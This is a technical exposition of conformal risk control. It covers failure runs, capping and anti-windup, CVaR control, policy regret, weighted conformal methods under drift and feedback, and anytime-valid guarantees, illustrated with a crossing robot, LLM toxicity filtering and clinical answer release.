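The size of β depends on the loss. For an arbitrary loss between 0 and 1, with i.i.d. data and a grid of 101 settings, the expected loss can exceed the target by up to 7.5 percentage points with 1,000 cases and by up to 0.8 points with 100,000.

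The bound on the excess is smaller for smooth losses. If L is the steepest slope that any single loss can have and s is the slope of the average loss where it crosses the target, the excess is at most L/(s(n + 1)), or 0.4 points for L/s = 4 and n = 1,000 cases. This requires the average loss to stay away from the target at all settings more aggressive than the one where it crosses. If it came close to the target again at one of those settings, one additional case could make the chosen setting jump from one place to the other.

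Angelopoulos also considers a model that answers only when its confidence is above a threshold, where the user wants to limit the share of wrong answers among those given. Raising the threshold can increase this share because it may remove correct answers first. The excess depends on how far the chosen threshold moves in the confidence ranking when one case is removed. If the largest such move is five places on average, the target is 10 per cent and there are 1,000 cases, β is 0.9 percentage points. Angelopoulos adds β directly to the permitted error rate, but his derivation requires first dividing it by the share of questions the model answers. If the model answers half of them, the excess can be 1.8 points.

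## Runs of failures, rare severe losses and a world that reacts

The long-run bound limits only the average loss, even when the fallback works, every loss arrives on time and the loss measures the right harm. Failures may still come all at once, a few may be far worse than the rest, and the system's own behaviour may make its environment more hostile.

### A quiet period followed by a run of failures

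Suppose the target is 0.05, the step size is 0.1, K is 1, and λ starts at its safe value of 0. Each round without loss raises λ by 0.005, so 1,000 such rounds take it to 5. Then conditions change, and every action taken with λ above 0 brings a loss of 1. Each failure lowers λ by 0.095. After 52 failures in a row λ is still 0.06, so the system fails a 53rd time before it reaches the fallback.

The average loss over the 1,053 rounds is 53/1,053, or 0.0503, and the bound is 0.05 + 1/1,053, or 0.0509. The controller therefore kept its guarantee, but a 54th loss would have broken it.

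A different step size would hardly change the length of the run. A quiet period of Q rounds raises λ by Qηε, and each failure lowers it by η(1 − ε), so the number of failures that cancel the rise is about

Qε/(1 − ε).

The step size η cancels out. With a 5 per cent target, the system can fail once for every 19 earlier rounds without a failure. At 50 crossings a day, if the robot goes 20 days (1,000 crossings) without a breach, it may then breach the clearance on every crossing for a little over a day.

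The teenagers gain almost no extra breaches by waiting for quiet crossings before they jump out, but they can choose when the breaches occur. A run can also happen without an opponent. A winter with few pedestrians would raise λ in the same way, and the first warm weekend could start the run. The example is a worst case because it assumes that every setting above 0 fails. If only settings above 2 failed, the run would end after 32 failures.

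Prediction sets have the same problem. *conformalForecast* (2026), which describes a software package for time-series forecasts, warns that correct coverage in the long run does not imply correct coverage in every local window. Angelopoulos and colleagues saw this when they applied the proportional and integral parts of their PID method to Google's share price from 2006 to 2014. Coverage was steady for most of the series but began to swing towards the end. They attribute this partly to the running total of errors, which can be close to its target after a long time even if recent coverage is not. They suggest summing errors only over a recent window.

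A strict limit on the total number of misses so far does not prevent long runs of them. *The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction* (Liu, 2026) studies forecasters that must stay within a quota of misses after every round. With a 5 per cent target, they may miss at most 0.05t outcomes in the first t rounds, rounded down. One of Liu's examples is a factory whose budget for correcting missed faults grows by one unit for every ten parts. The factory can't spend a unit before it arrives, so it can't overspend now and make up for it with good results later. But unused quota carries over. After 1,000 rounds without a miss, a 5 per cent quota allows 52 misses in a row, one fewer than the conformal controller.

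### Capping the control variable

An upper limit on λ does shorten the runs. After each round, the capped controller applies the usual update and, if the result is above the cap, uses the cap instead. The new λ is then never higher than the usual update would make it, so

new λ ≤ old λ + η(ε − loss), and therefore loss ≤ ε + (old λ − new λ)/η.

When we add this up over any w consecutive rounds, the intermediate values of λ cancel:

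total loss over w rounds ≤ εw + (λ at the start − λ at the end)/η.

At the start, λ is at most the cap. At the end, it is at least the safe λ minus Kη, because the earlier proof of that floor still works. The proof concerns only rounds in which λ is below the safe λ, and a cap at or above the safe λ changes nothing there. This gives

total loss over any w rounds ≤ εw + (cap − safe λ)/η + K.

If the window starts with the first round, λ at the start is simply the first λ, so the original long-run bound also holds.

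If λ is capped at 1 in the example, it reaches the cap after 200 quiet rounds and stays there. The run then lasts 11 failures instead of 53. The next table shows how many losses an opponent can cause after 10,000 quiet rounds by causing one whenever λ is above 0.

| Rounds after the quiet period | Losses without a cap | Losses with a cap of 1 | Limit with a cap of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 11 | 12 |
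| 100 | 100 | 15 | 16 |
| 1,000 | 550 | 60 | 61 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 510 | 511 |

Once there is a cap, raising the step size from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts the run from 11 failures to 3, but it also makes λ move more abruptly.

A cap must limit how aggressive the forecaster can become, but not how cautious. Angelopoulos and colleagues also tried a version of adaptive conformal inference (ACI) that never outputs infinite sets, and they note that it no longer has a guarantee. Because that version limits caution, it may have no safe setting left.

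A low cap can keep a system cautious when more aggressive behaviour would be harmless, and the average loss may then stay well below the target. A cap does not restrict the system if higher values of λ would not change its behaviour. For the robot in the square, a cap of λ = 3 meets this condition because its margin is already zero there. Without a cap, a robot that has drifted up to λ = 5 needs 22 breaches before it keeps any margin.

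### Integrator windup

Control engineers have long dealt with the same delay, which they call *integrator windup*. An integral controller sets its output according to the sum of all past errors. This is useful because, as Åström and Murray (2020) explain in *Feedback Systems*, if the process settles, it must settle with zero error, since otherwise the sum would keep changing. This doesn't require an accurate model of the process. The conformal controller works the same way, since λ equals its first value plus η times the sum of all past differences between the target and the loss.

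The trouble starts when the machinery reaches a physical limit. A fully open valve cannot open further, but the sum of past errors keeps growing for as long as the error lasts. When the error changes sign, the valve stays fully open until the new errors have cancelled the excess.

*SPPID* (2026), a paper on constrained optimisation, describes an even closer parallel to λ. An integral controller sets how strongly to enforce a constraint. While the constraint holds with room to spare, the controller's internal state falls without limit, much as λ rises without limit in quiet rounds.

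Sarhadi (2026), in *Simple yet Effective Anti-windup Techniques for Amplitude and Rate Saturation*, reviews the usual remedies. Engineers may clip the integrator's output, often at 50 to 80 per cent of the machinery's range, which corresponds to capping λ. They may also freeze the integrator at the limit, or reduce its input in proportion to the gap between the commanded output and the output the machinery delivers. Sarhadi simulated the steering of an underwater vehicle whose rudder had a limited angle and turning speed. Controllers that did not account for these limits became unstable. Simple corrections with one extra parameter kept the vehicle on course about as well as a method that plans ahead using a model of the vehicle.

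### Equal averages, unequal harm

A cap limits how many losses occur close together, but it does not distinguish many small losses from a few large ones. Suppose one system loses 0.05 in every round, while another loses 1 in 5 per cent of rounds and nothing otherwise. Both have an average loss of 0.05, so they are equivalent under the long-run bound. But most people would not consider them equally bad if a loss of 0.05 meant a bruise and a loss of 1 meant a broken leg.

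*Conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR) is the average of the worst fraction of losses. For the worst 5 per cent, CVaR is 0.05 for the first system and 1 for the second, so a limit on it would distinguish the two systems. A limit on the average loss can miss the worst moments. The simulated robots, for example, kept a safe average distance from pedestrians but still collided with them.

The controller's proof does not apply directly to CVaR. It adds up losses round by round, but whether a loss belongs to the worst 5 per cent depends on all the other losses. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk Via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference*, get around this with a formula that Rockafellar and Uryasev published in 2000. Let q be the worst fraction, such as 0.05. Then CVaR is the smallest value that the following expression takes for any threshold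 c:

c + (average amount by which losses exceed c)/q,

where a loss below c counts as an excess of zero.

For example, suppose that 95 out of 100 losses are 0.1 and the other five are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The worst 5 per cent average 0.6. With the threshold c = 0.1, the excesses total 2.5, or 0.025 per round, and the formula gives 0.1 + 0.025/0.05 = 0.6. With c = 0.5 it gives 0.68, and with c = 0 it gives 2.5. A badly chosen threshold can only overstate the CVaR.

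### Two linked updates

For a fixed c, the expression is an ordinary average of one number per round, the *surrogate loss*, which equals c plus the excess over c divided by q. The controller can keep such an average near a target. The best c is not known in advance, so the method of Chen and colleagues adjusts two numbers after each round:

1. It changes λ by η × (target − surrogate loss), which is the usual update with the surrogate loss in place of the loss.
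2. It sets c to the threshold that would have given the lowest total surrogate loss so far, after adding a penalty for moving away from the middle of the range. The penalty stops c from jumping about in the early rounds.

With q = 0.05, c = 0.1, a target of 0.2 and η = 0.05, a loss of 0.05 gives a surrogate loss of 0.1 and raises λ by 0.005. A loss of 0.3 gives a surrogate loss of 0.1 + 0.2/0.05 = 4.1 and lowers λ by 0.195. A loss of 1 gives 18.1 and lowers λ by 0.895. Severe losses therefore lower λ sharply, while mild losses all raise it by the same amount.

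The formula requires one threshold c for the whole sequence, so changing c from round to round can understate the CVaR. If c always equalled the next loss, the surrogate loss would equal the loss itself, and its average would be the plain mean. For the system with rare losses of 1, that average would be 0.05, although the CVaR is 1. The forecaster whose discs were always slightly too small exploited the same gap to beat every fixed threshold.

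Chen and colleagues therefore prove an upper and a lower limit on the total surrogate loss, both within order √T of the best fixed threshold's total. The lower limit rules out the misleading average. The upper limit helps stop λ from falling too far, because at the fallback the loss is zero but the surrogate loss is still c. If c is above the target, λ keeps falling until c comes down.

The result is that, on any sequence of bounded losses,

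CVaR ≤ target + C/√T

for some constant C, provided that a low enough λ brings the smallest possible loss. For the worst 15 per cent of losses, a target of 0.1, a step size of 0.05 and a first λ of 0.5, the constants in the proofs give a bound of about 0.26 after 10,000 rounds and 0.115 after a million. The bound on the mean shrinks much faster, at a rate of 1/T. With the same step size and start, a safe λ of 0 and K = 1, the ordinary controller exceeds its target by at most 0.0011 after 10,000 rounds.

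Chen and colleagues call the slower rate the price of nonlinearity, but a cruder method avoids it. Setting c to 0 in the formula shows that CVaR is at most the mean loss divided by q. The ordinary controller with a target of 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.015 for the mean therefore keeps the CVaR below 0.108 after 10,000 rounds. However, this target is far too strict when losses are even. A constant loss of 0.1 has an acceptable CVaR of 0.1, but its mean is more than six times the target. Learning a good threshold leads to the slower rate, but it lets the system be less cautious.

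### Toxic text and share portfolios

In one experiment, Chen and colleagues filtered the output of Llama 3.2-3B, a small language model. In each round the system withheld every candidate response with a toxicity score above λ. The loss was the highest true toxicity among the responses it showed, or zero if it showed none. The "true" scores came from a classifier instead of human judges, and the filter's scores came from a version of the same classifier retrained on a biased sample.

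The target CVaR was 0.1 over the worst 15 per cent of rounds. The researchers kept the mix of responses constant in one test, made it gradually more toxic in another and added sudden jumps in a third. The CVaR settled near the target each time, and λ fell as the responses became more toxic. A fixed λ, calibrated on 1,000 samples, kept the CVaR well below the target in all three tests, so the adaptive filter's only advantage was that it withheld less text. The changes in toxicity followed a schedule that did not depend on λ, so these tests do not show how well the method works against an opponent who reacts to λ.

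The other experiment used market data from 1991 to 2025. λ is the share of a portfolio held in the S&P 500, with the rest in ten-year US Treasury bonds. The target is an average loss of 1 per cent on the worst 15 per cent of days. Over rolling windows of 180 days, the CVaR stayed close to the target, with modest rises around the dot-com crash, the 2008 crisis and the turbulence after 2020. The theorem covers only the whole sequence, so these windows show behaviour that it does not guarantee.

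For comparison, Chen and colleagues also chose a fixed share of stocks using the first 1,000 days. Over the full period, its CVaR rose sharply in 2008 and after the pandemic. Their accounts of 1991–2001 conflict. In the main text they describe the fixed share as too cautious, but in an appendix they report that its CVaR eventually exceeded the target. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to this experiment either, because it assumes that the lowest settings bring the smallest possible loss, and a portfolio held entirely in bonds can still lose money.

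CVaR is also an average, but over fewer rounds. The worst 5 per cent of 10,000 rounds is 500 rounds, so a single loss of 1 adds at most 0.002 to the CVaR.

### Harm that ends the sequence

Some harms end a deployment, so no later rounds can offset them. Suppose the robot keeps the required clearance on its first 999 crossings, then knocks someone into the path of a lorry on the 1,000th, and the operator withdraws it for good. Its final average loss is 0.001, far below the target of 0.05.

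No bound of this form can rule out such an event. It limits the total loss to εT plus an allowance, which is at least K for the conformal controller when λ starts at or above its safe value. The limit therefore always allows at least one loss of 1.

Setting the target to zero does not solve the problem, because λ can then never rise. A robot that starts at the kerb stays there forever, and one that starts with a higher λ becomes more cautious only after it has done some harm. Assigning a larger loss to the catastrophe doesn't help either, because the allowance grows with the largest possible loss and so still permits one catastrophe.

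The operator could instead count a loss of 1 in every round after the accident, because the death is permanent. The average loss would then rise towards 1, but eventual safety would fail, as it does for other systems that can destroy their own fallback.

Designers can try to prevent catastrophes by limiting a milder event that often precedes them, such as a breach of the clearance. This requires knowing how often the milder event leads to the catastrophe. In the earlier example, the bound allowed 520 breaches in 10,000 crossings. If each breach has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a serious injury, the probability of at least one such injury in 520 breaches is 41 per cent. Keeping that probability below 1 per cent would allow at most ten breaches. But the 1 in 1,000 figure is the kind of assumption about probabilities that the long-run bound was designed to avoid, and an opponent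 could make it false.

### Policy regret

The long-run bound still holds when the world reacts to the decisions, as long as the fallback works. But it only compares the average loss with the target and does not show what losses a different policy would have incurred.

Suppose the robot starts aggressively and scares people in its first week, and they respond by blocking its way whenever it leaves the kerb. With a 5 per cent target, it ends up waiting for 19 rounds and breaching the clearance in the twentieth. The bound holds for this robot and also for a more considerate one, which might have crossed every time without a breach because nobody would have wanted to block it.

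Ordinary regret does not reveal the difference. Arora and colleagues explain that it compares the player with someone in an impossible situation, where the adversary reacts to the player's real actions while the player secretly takes other ones. Suppose that the robot can drive politely or pushily, that the loss counts delays as well as breaches, and that the crowd reacts to how the robot drove last time:

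| Previous crossing | Loss if polite now | Loss if pushy now |
|---|---|---|
| Polite | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Pushy | 0.6 | 0.5 |

In every round, pushy driving loses 0.1 less than polite driving would with the same crowd. A robot that is always pushy loses 0.5 per round and has no regret, because it would have lost 0.6 by driving politely among the same crowds. But a robot that was always polite would have met friendlier crowds and lost only 0.2 per round.

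*Policy regret* is the player's total loss minus what the player would have lost by taking the best fixed action from the start, with the adversary reacting to that action. Over 1,000 rounds, ignoring the first, the pushy robot has a policy regret of 300. The polite robot has a policy regret of zero but an ordinary regret of 100, since pushy driving would have saved 0.1 with each crowd it met. An algorithm that keeps ordinary regret low will therefore learn to be pushy. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* concludes that ordinary regret has no natural interpretation when the adversary adapts.

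No algorithm can guarantee low policy regret against every adaptive adversary. Arora and colleagues prove this with the adversary described earlier, which punishes one first action forever. If there are two actions, at least one of them has probability one half or more of being the player's first choice. The adversary punishes that one and causes no other losses. The player's expected total loss is then at least (T − 1)/2, whereas always taking the other action would have caused no loss. The player cannot learn to avoid the mistake because the first action is chosen only once.

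### Worlds that forget

Low policy regret becomes possible if the adversary reacts only to the learner's last m actions. Arora and colleagues modify an ordinary learning algorithm so that it repeats each action for a batch of τ rounds and receives only the batch's average loss. After the first m rounds of a batch, the adversary is reacting only to the current action, so the remaining losses are those the learner would incur if it always played that action.

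In the crowd example, m is 1. Suppose the robot holds each style for 47 crossings. Polite driving after a pushy batch has a loss of 0.6 on the first crossing and 0.2 on each later one, an average of 0.209. Pushy driving after a polite batch has a loss of 0.1 on the first crossing and 0.5 on each later one, an average of 0.491. The algorithm can now use these averages to identify polite driving as the better style.

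If R(J) is the algorithm's bound on ordinary regret over J rounds, the new policy regret is at most

τR(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

Longer batches reduce the loss from switching, the middle term, but they give the algorithm fewer chances to learn. For EXP3, a standard algorithm that observes only the losses of its own actions, the best batch length makes policy regret grow like T^(2/3). With two actions, m = 1, a million rounds and batches of 47, the bound on policy regret is about 42,700, or 0.043 per round.

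This assumption excludes lasting grudges and permanent damage. Arora and colleagues compare it with an earlier result by Ryabko and Hutter, who showed that a learner can eventually do well in environments that allow rapid recovery from mistakes.

### Sets of models

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) uses deliberately incomplete models to describe a world that reacts. For each action, these models give a set of probability distributions over outcomes instead of a single one. The distribution in each round can be any member of the set and can depend on everything that has happened so far. One of the paper's examples is a household robot. Fixed probabilities are a fairly good description of its own movements and the objects it handles, but people's behaviour can only be narrowed down to a set of distributions, and it may depend on how the robot treated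 them before.

The learner starts with a collection of such models and does not know which are true. For a true model, each action has a worst expected reward over its set of distributions, and the benchmark is the highest of these. Regret is the shortfall from that benchmark. Appel and Kosoy avoid using the best action in hindsight as the benchmark because earlier work found problems of this kind in which regret against it must be exponential in the episode length.

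What counts as one action matters here, as it did for batches. If an action is a single crossing, the worst loss is 0.6 for polite driving and 0.5 for pushy driving, so the benchmark is 0.5, which the pushy robot already achieves. If an action is a policy for an episode of 50 crossings, the benchmark becomes the worst average loss of polite driving, which is (0.6 + 49 × 0.2)/50 = 0.208.

For episodic problems with finitely many states and actions, Appel and Kosoy prove that regret can grow as slowly as √T over T episodes, up to logarithmic factors, but their algorithm is not computationally efficient. Their guarantee also does not protect against a mistake that ruins everything afterwards. A true model has to allow for whatever could happen after any history, including one containing such a mistake. The set of outcomes it allows for each action must therefore include one with no reward, so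 the benchmark is zero and any algorithm meets it.

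## What assumptions about the data buy, and what worst-case protection costs

A bound that holds for every sequence can cover only an average over many rounds. To limit the chance of a breach on the next crossing, the operator has to assume something about how that crossing relates to earlier ones. Exchangeability is enough, but the operator could instead assume that the mix of crowds has changed in an exactly known way, that only the robot's own behaviour has changed, or merely that the crowds change slowly.

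### A known change in the mix of cases

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) assumes *covariate shift*, which means that the mix of cases changes but the probability of each outcome for a given kind of case stays the same.

Suppose 80 of the 100 calibration crossings were quiet and 20 were busy. After the railway station opens, 40 per cent of crossings are quiet and 60 per cent are busy. A quiet crossing is now half as likely as before, and a busy one is three times as likely. These *likelihood ratios* become the weights of the calibration crossings, 0.5 for each quiet one and 3 for each busy one.

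If the data are exchangeable, each of the 101 cases is equally likely to be the new one. Under covariate shift, each case's probability of being the new one is proportional to its weight. The rest of the rank argument still works if a weighted quantile of the scores replaces the ordinary one. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) applies the same weights to other losses.

In the earlier table, λ = 1.8 led to four breaches in 100 crossings. Suppose one was on a quiet crossing and three were on busy ones. Their weights add up to 9.5, out of 100 for all the crossings. If the next crossing is busy, the rule adds it with a weight of 3 and a loss of 1, which gives 12.5/103, or 12.1 per cent. This is above the 5 per cent target, so λ = 1.8 no longer qualifies.

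At λ = 1 there was one breach. If it was on a busy crossing, the result is 3.5/100.5, or 3.5 per cent, when the next crossing is quiet, and 6/103, or 5.8 per cent, when the next crossing is busy. The robot may therefore use λ = 1 in a quiet square but has to be more cautious in a busy one, which keeps its expected loss over the new mix of crossings to at most 5 per cent.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections. They created a shift by drawing test cases with unequal probabilities, so they knew the correct weights. With a 90 per cent target, ordinary conformal intervals covered 90.2 per cent of outcomes without the shift and 82.2 per cent with it. Weighting brought coverage back to 90.8 per cent, on average over 5,000 random splits.

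Coverage varied more from split to split with the weights because a few heavily weighted cases determined the result. A common measure of this effect is the *effective sample size*, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. For the 100 crossings in the square, it is 100²/200 = 50, so they are about as informative as 50 equally weighted crossings.

The guarantee holds however large the shift is, provided that the weights are right and every kind of new case could also have occurred in the calibration data. An operator can estimate the weights from many new cases without waiting for their outcomes. The guarantee also assumes that each kind of case still behaves as before, which the operator can check only by observing outcomes. If the new commuters walk faster than the old busy crowds did, the weights do not correct for the difference.

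### Slow drift of an unknown kind

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, do not require the operator to know what has changed. The operator fixes a weight between 0 and 1 for each calibration case in advance, usually with lower weights for older cases. The new case has weight 1. The coverage then falls short of its target by at most

(w₁d₁ + … + wₙdₙ)/(w₁ + … + wₙ + 1),

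where wᵢ is the weight of case i and dᵢ measures how much it would matter if case i and the new case changed places. Precisely, dᵢ is the total variation distance between the distributions of the whole sequence before and after the swap. For independent cases, it is at most twice the distance between the distributions of the two cases.

In the proof, we swap the new case into a position chosen at random, with probability equal to that position's share of the total weight. Cases with scores above the weighted quantile hold at most a share ε of the weight, so if the swap left the distribution unchanged, the new score would be above the quantile with probability at most ε. A swap with case i can change any probability by at most dᵢ, so the loss of coverage is at most the weighted average of these distances.

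In an earlier example, each of 100 calibration crossings was at a distance of 0.01 from the new one, and adding up the distances gave a useless bound of 1.05. If the crossings are independent, the bound can use the average distance instead, which lowers it to about 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.07, even with equal weights.

*Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* extends this result to any bounded loss that never falls as λ rises. The operator adds 1 to both the weighted total of past losses and the total weight, then picks the largest λ for which the first sum divided by the second is at most ε. The expected loss is then at most ε plus the same weighted average of distances.

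For example, suppose that the operator has 1,000 independent past crossings, and that a crossing made a rounds ago is at a distance of at most 0.0001a from the next one. Over 1,000 crossings, the probability of an event can then change by up to 10 percentage points. The operator gives that crossing the weight ρᵃ, where ρ is a number up to 1. With a target of 0.05, the results are as follows:

| ρ | Next crossing's share of the weight | Largest weighted average of past losses allowed | Possible excess from drift | Bound on the expected loss |
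|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0490 | 0.1000 | 0.1500 |
| 0.99 | 1% | 0.0404 | 0.0198 | 0.0698 |
| 0.98 | 2% | 0.0306 | 0.0098 | 0.0598 |
| 0.95 | 5% | none | – | robot stays at the kerb |

A smaller ρ reduces the excess from drift but relies on fewer crossings. At ρ = 0.95, the loss of 1 that the rule assigns to the next crossing alone uses up the whole target. An operator who trusts the assumed drift rate could choose ρ = 0.99 and set the target to 0.03, which lowers the bound to 0.0498.

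*Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* explains weights of this shape as the result of minimising the excess from drift while keeping the weights spread out, as measured by their entropy. Concentrated weights reduce the effective sample size, and *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) warns that the variance of a weighted method can become very large when that size is small. With ρ = 0.99, the effective sample size is about 199, although the operator has 1,000 crossings.

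Fixed weights do not reduce coverage if the data are exchangeable, because every distance is then zero. For prediction sets, only drift in the error scores matters, so the relevant distances are still zero if pedestrians start wearing different clothes but the predictor's errors stay the same.

Barber and colleagues tested weighted conformal prediction on records of electricity use in Australia. Its coverage stayed close to the 90 per cent target, while the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell far below the target for a long stretch.

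In most applications nobody knows the distances, so the operator can't calculate the bound. Barber and colleagues argue that a rough idea of the drift is enough to choose sensible weights, but sensible weights don't guarantee 5 per cent. The teenagers can change their behaviour completely from one crossing to the next, so the distances may be close to 1, which would make the bound useless.

### What weights add to an adaptive method

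An operator can also combine weights with the adaptive conformal inference (ACI) update, as Opoku and Banahene did in their study of drifting prompts to language models. Their method gives more weight to past prompts that resemble the current one. If the current prompt is unlike any earlier one, the method relies more on the most recent prompts.

The long-run bound is the same for every choice of weights because the weights do not change what ACI does when its setting falls below 0 or rises above 1.

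They do affect the bound for a single prompt. With a fixed setting, the chance that the next score exceeds the threshold is at most ε plus twice the weighted average distance between the score distributions of past prompts and the current one. This bound assumes that scores are independent given the prompts and that the score distribution for prompts with the same features doesn't change. When ACI adjusts the setting over time, the bound needs an extra term for sampling error. At the effective sample size in the exam-question test, that term alone is about 11.5 percentage points, more than the 10 per cent target.

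We therefore have to judge from the experiments whether the similarity weights help. On simulated prompts, the full method failed in 9.0 per cent of the rounds just after a shift. Removing only the similarity weights lowered the failure rate to 8.8 per cent, while removing the ACI update raised it to 21.4 per cent. On the toxicity data from GPT-2, the full method failed in 9.5 per cent of the rounds after a shift, compared with 10.0 per cent for ACI with a short window of recent data and 9.3 per cent for ACI with the longest window tested.

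The shortest window worked best on the simulated prompts, and the longest worked best on the toxicity data. In both cases the weighted method performed about as well as a window of middling quality, so its main advantage is that the operator doesn't have to choose a window. Even this advantage is small, because the method of Gibbs and Candès that runs several step sizes in parallel did as well or better in most tests.

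### Changes that the system causes itself

A robot that learns from its crossings will start to choose different paths, so its old data will no longer reflect how it behaves. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) distinguishes this *feedback covariate shift*, in which the new distribution depends on the calibration data, from ordinary covariate shift, in which it does not. The dependence arises here because the robot used those data to decide how to behave.

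The advantage of this kind of change is that the robot can calculate how likely it was to choose a path before and how likely it is to choose it now, even though it can't know how people will respond. *Conformal Policy Control* uses these probabilities to decide how far a system may depart from its old behaviour.

The method starts with two *policies*, decision rules that choose actions at random with stated probabilities. One is a safe policy with an expected loss of at most ε. The other is a new policy that was trained to perform better but has not been tested. The method uses a control variable λ to limit the ratio between their probabilities. For each action, it takes the smaller of the new policy's probability and λ times the safe policy's probability. It then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

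Suppose the safe policy drives around the edge of the square in 90 per cent of crossings, between groups in 9 per cent and straight through the crowd in 1 per cent. The new policy chooses these routes with probabilities of 10, 30 and 60 per cent. In 1,000 crossings, the safe policy had nine breaches in 900 trips around the edge, four in 90 between groups and three in 10 straight through.

| λ | Edge | Between groups | Straight through | Estimated breach rate |
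|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 9% | 1% | 1.7% |
| 1 | 50% | 45% | 5% | 4.5% |
| 2 | 33% | 60% | 7% | 5.6% |
| 60 | 10% | 30% | 60% | 24.0% |

At λ = 0.1 the robot follows the safe policy, and at λ = 60 it follows the new one. At λ = 1 a trip around the edge is 0.56 times as likely as under the safe policy, and the other two paths are five times as likely. Weighted by these ratios, the breaches add up to 9 × 0.56 + 7 × 5 = 40, out of a total weight of 1,000. The method then adds the next crossing with the largest possible weight, 5, and a loss of 1, which gives an estimate of 45/1,005, or 4.5 per cent.

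The operator starts with a small λ and raises it until the estimate exceeds the target. With a target of 5 per cent and the values in the table, the search stops at λ = 2 and the robot uses λ = 1. Stopping at the first failure matters because the expected loss may not rise steadily with λ, so a larger value might pass by luck.

The expected loss of the resulting policy is at most ε plus a term for instability. With ε = 0.05, if replacing one calibration case changes the chosen λ by 1 per cent on average, the bound is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0595. This resembles Angelopoulos's stability result for losses that can rise and fall as λ increases. But that result assumes that the data are exchangeable and that λ changes the loss of each case, whereas here λ changes how often the system takes each action.

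The theorem assumes bounded losses, a policy that really is safe, and policies whose probabilities the system can calculate. It also assumes that the same situations keep arising with the same frequency and that a given action has the same effects as before. The last assumption fails if, for example, a crowd becomes hostile after a week of pushy driving.

After several rounds of learning, the exact weights require a sum over every possible order of the past cases. Nobody can compute this for more than a few cases, so the experiments approximate the weights by treating all the earlier policies as one mixture, and the theorem does not cover this approximation.

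In one experiment, a program chose which data to learn from, and some choices violated a constraint. The method kept violations to the 20 per cent target on three datasets while the program's prediction errors fell. In another experiment, a small language model proposed sequences in a simulated protein design task. Without control, more than 80 per cent of its proposals became infeasible. Moderate control slightly improved the best results, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. These improvements came at targets that allowed more than 60 per cent of proposals to be infeasible, a failure rate that would be unacceptable for a robot near people.

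### High probability instead of expectation

Conformal policy control limits expected loss only on average over calibration datasets, so an unlucky dataset can still lead to a risky policy. In *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026) aim to limit how often this happens, so that the chosen policy's expected loss exceeds ε with probability at most δ (for example, 0.1).

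An operator who compares many candidate policies will tend to pick one whose estimated risk is too low. A safety margin sized for a single policy is therefore too small for the selected one. Guo and colleagues use a margin that covers the largest underestimate among all the candidates. If the margin is 1.5 percentage points and the target is 5 per cent, only candidates with an estimated risk of 3.5 per cent or less qualify. If none does, the system uses a safe fallback.

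A simulation determines the margin. Each candidate's estimated risk is a weighted average of past losses, so each past case contributes to the estimate's error. The simulation multiplies every contribution by an independent random number from a bell curve with mean zero, adds up the results for each candidate, and records the largest total. After many repetitions, the 90th percentile of these recorded totals is the margin for δ = 0.1.

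The guarantee requires i.i.d. situations, a fixed and finite list of candidates, and a minimum probability for every action. The policies must also stabilize over time in a technical sense. The guarantee is asymptotic, so it gives no exact bound after any particular number of rounds. It also applies to each round separately, so with δ = 0.1, one in every ten rounds could use a policy that is too risky.

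Guo and colleagues tested the method on breast cancer diagnosis, stock selection and safety questions for a language model. It had the lowest risk of the methods they compared on all three tasks, and it met its high-probability target in practice. The diagnosis task began with only 50 cases, half of them for calibration, so the asymptotic theorem can't explain the early results. In the language-model task, the researchers fixed the sequence of models in advance, so that test did not include the feedback they designed the method to handle.

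*Conformal Policy Control* also compares methods on medical answers with no change of policy. Its generalised risk control did not keep the risk below the target with high probability. An older method with a high-probability guarantee for i.i.d. data kept the risk below the target, but was much more cautious.

### A guarantee at every moment

Sometimes the user needs a guarantee that holds at every round simultaneously. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, give the example of a hospital whose language model answers clinical questions. The contract allows at most 5 per cent of the released answers to fail an automatic check, and the hospital wants to be able to verify this at any time. A guarantee that holds with probability 95 per cent at each round separately is not enough, because it may well fail at some point over thousands of rounds.

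The tool for this is a *test supermartingale*, a quantity that starts at 1, never becomes negative, and is not expected to grow from one round to the next if a given hypothesis is true. We can think of it as the wealth of a gambler who bets against the hypothesis. By *Ville's inequality*, if the hypothesis is true, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. With δ = 0.05, for example, the gambler has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching 20.

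In the hospital, the hypothesis is that answers above a certain confidence level fail the check at least 5 per cent of the time. The gambler might multiply their wealth by 1.025 after every correct answer and by 0.525 after every failure. If exactly 5 per cent fail, the expected factor is 0.95 × 1.025 + 0.05 × 0.525 = 1, so the bet is fair. If more fail, the gambler loses money on average. Large wealth is therefore evidence that the confidence level is safe. Starting from 1, the gambler's wealth reaches 20 after 122 correct answers in a row.

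Khosravi and Huo run one such bet for each of 15 confidence levels and adjust the stakes as results arrive. They divide δ among the levels and allow for later restarts, which raises the required wealth from 20 to about 493. Reaching that wealth with the fixed stake above takes 252 correct answers in a row, or about 550 answers if 2 per cent are wrong. The system then releases answers that meet the least strict confidence level it has certified, or nothing if it has certified none.

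With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the failure rate among released answers is at all times at most ε, plus an allowance for drift, plus a term of order 1/√N, where N is the number of answers released so far. The data need not be exchangeable, and the hospital may keep training the model, but only between rounds. The theorem also assumes that less strict confidence levels never have lower failure rates, and that the failure rates at the certified levels stay reasonably stable.

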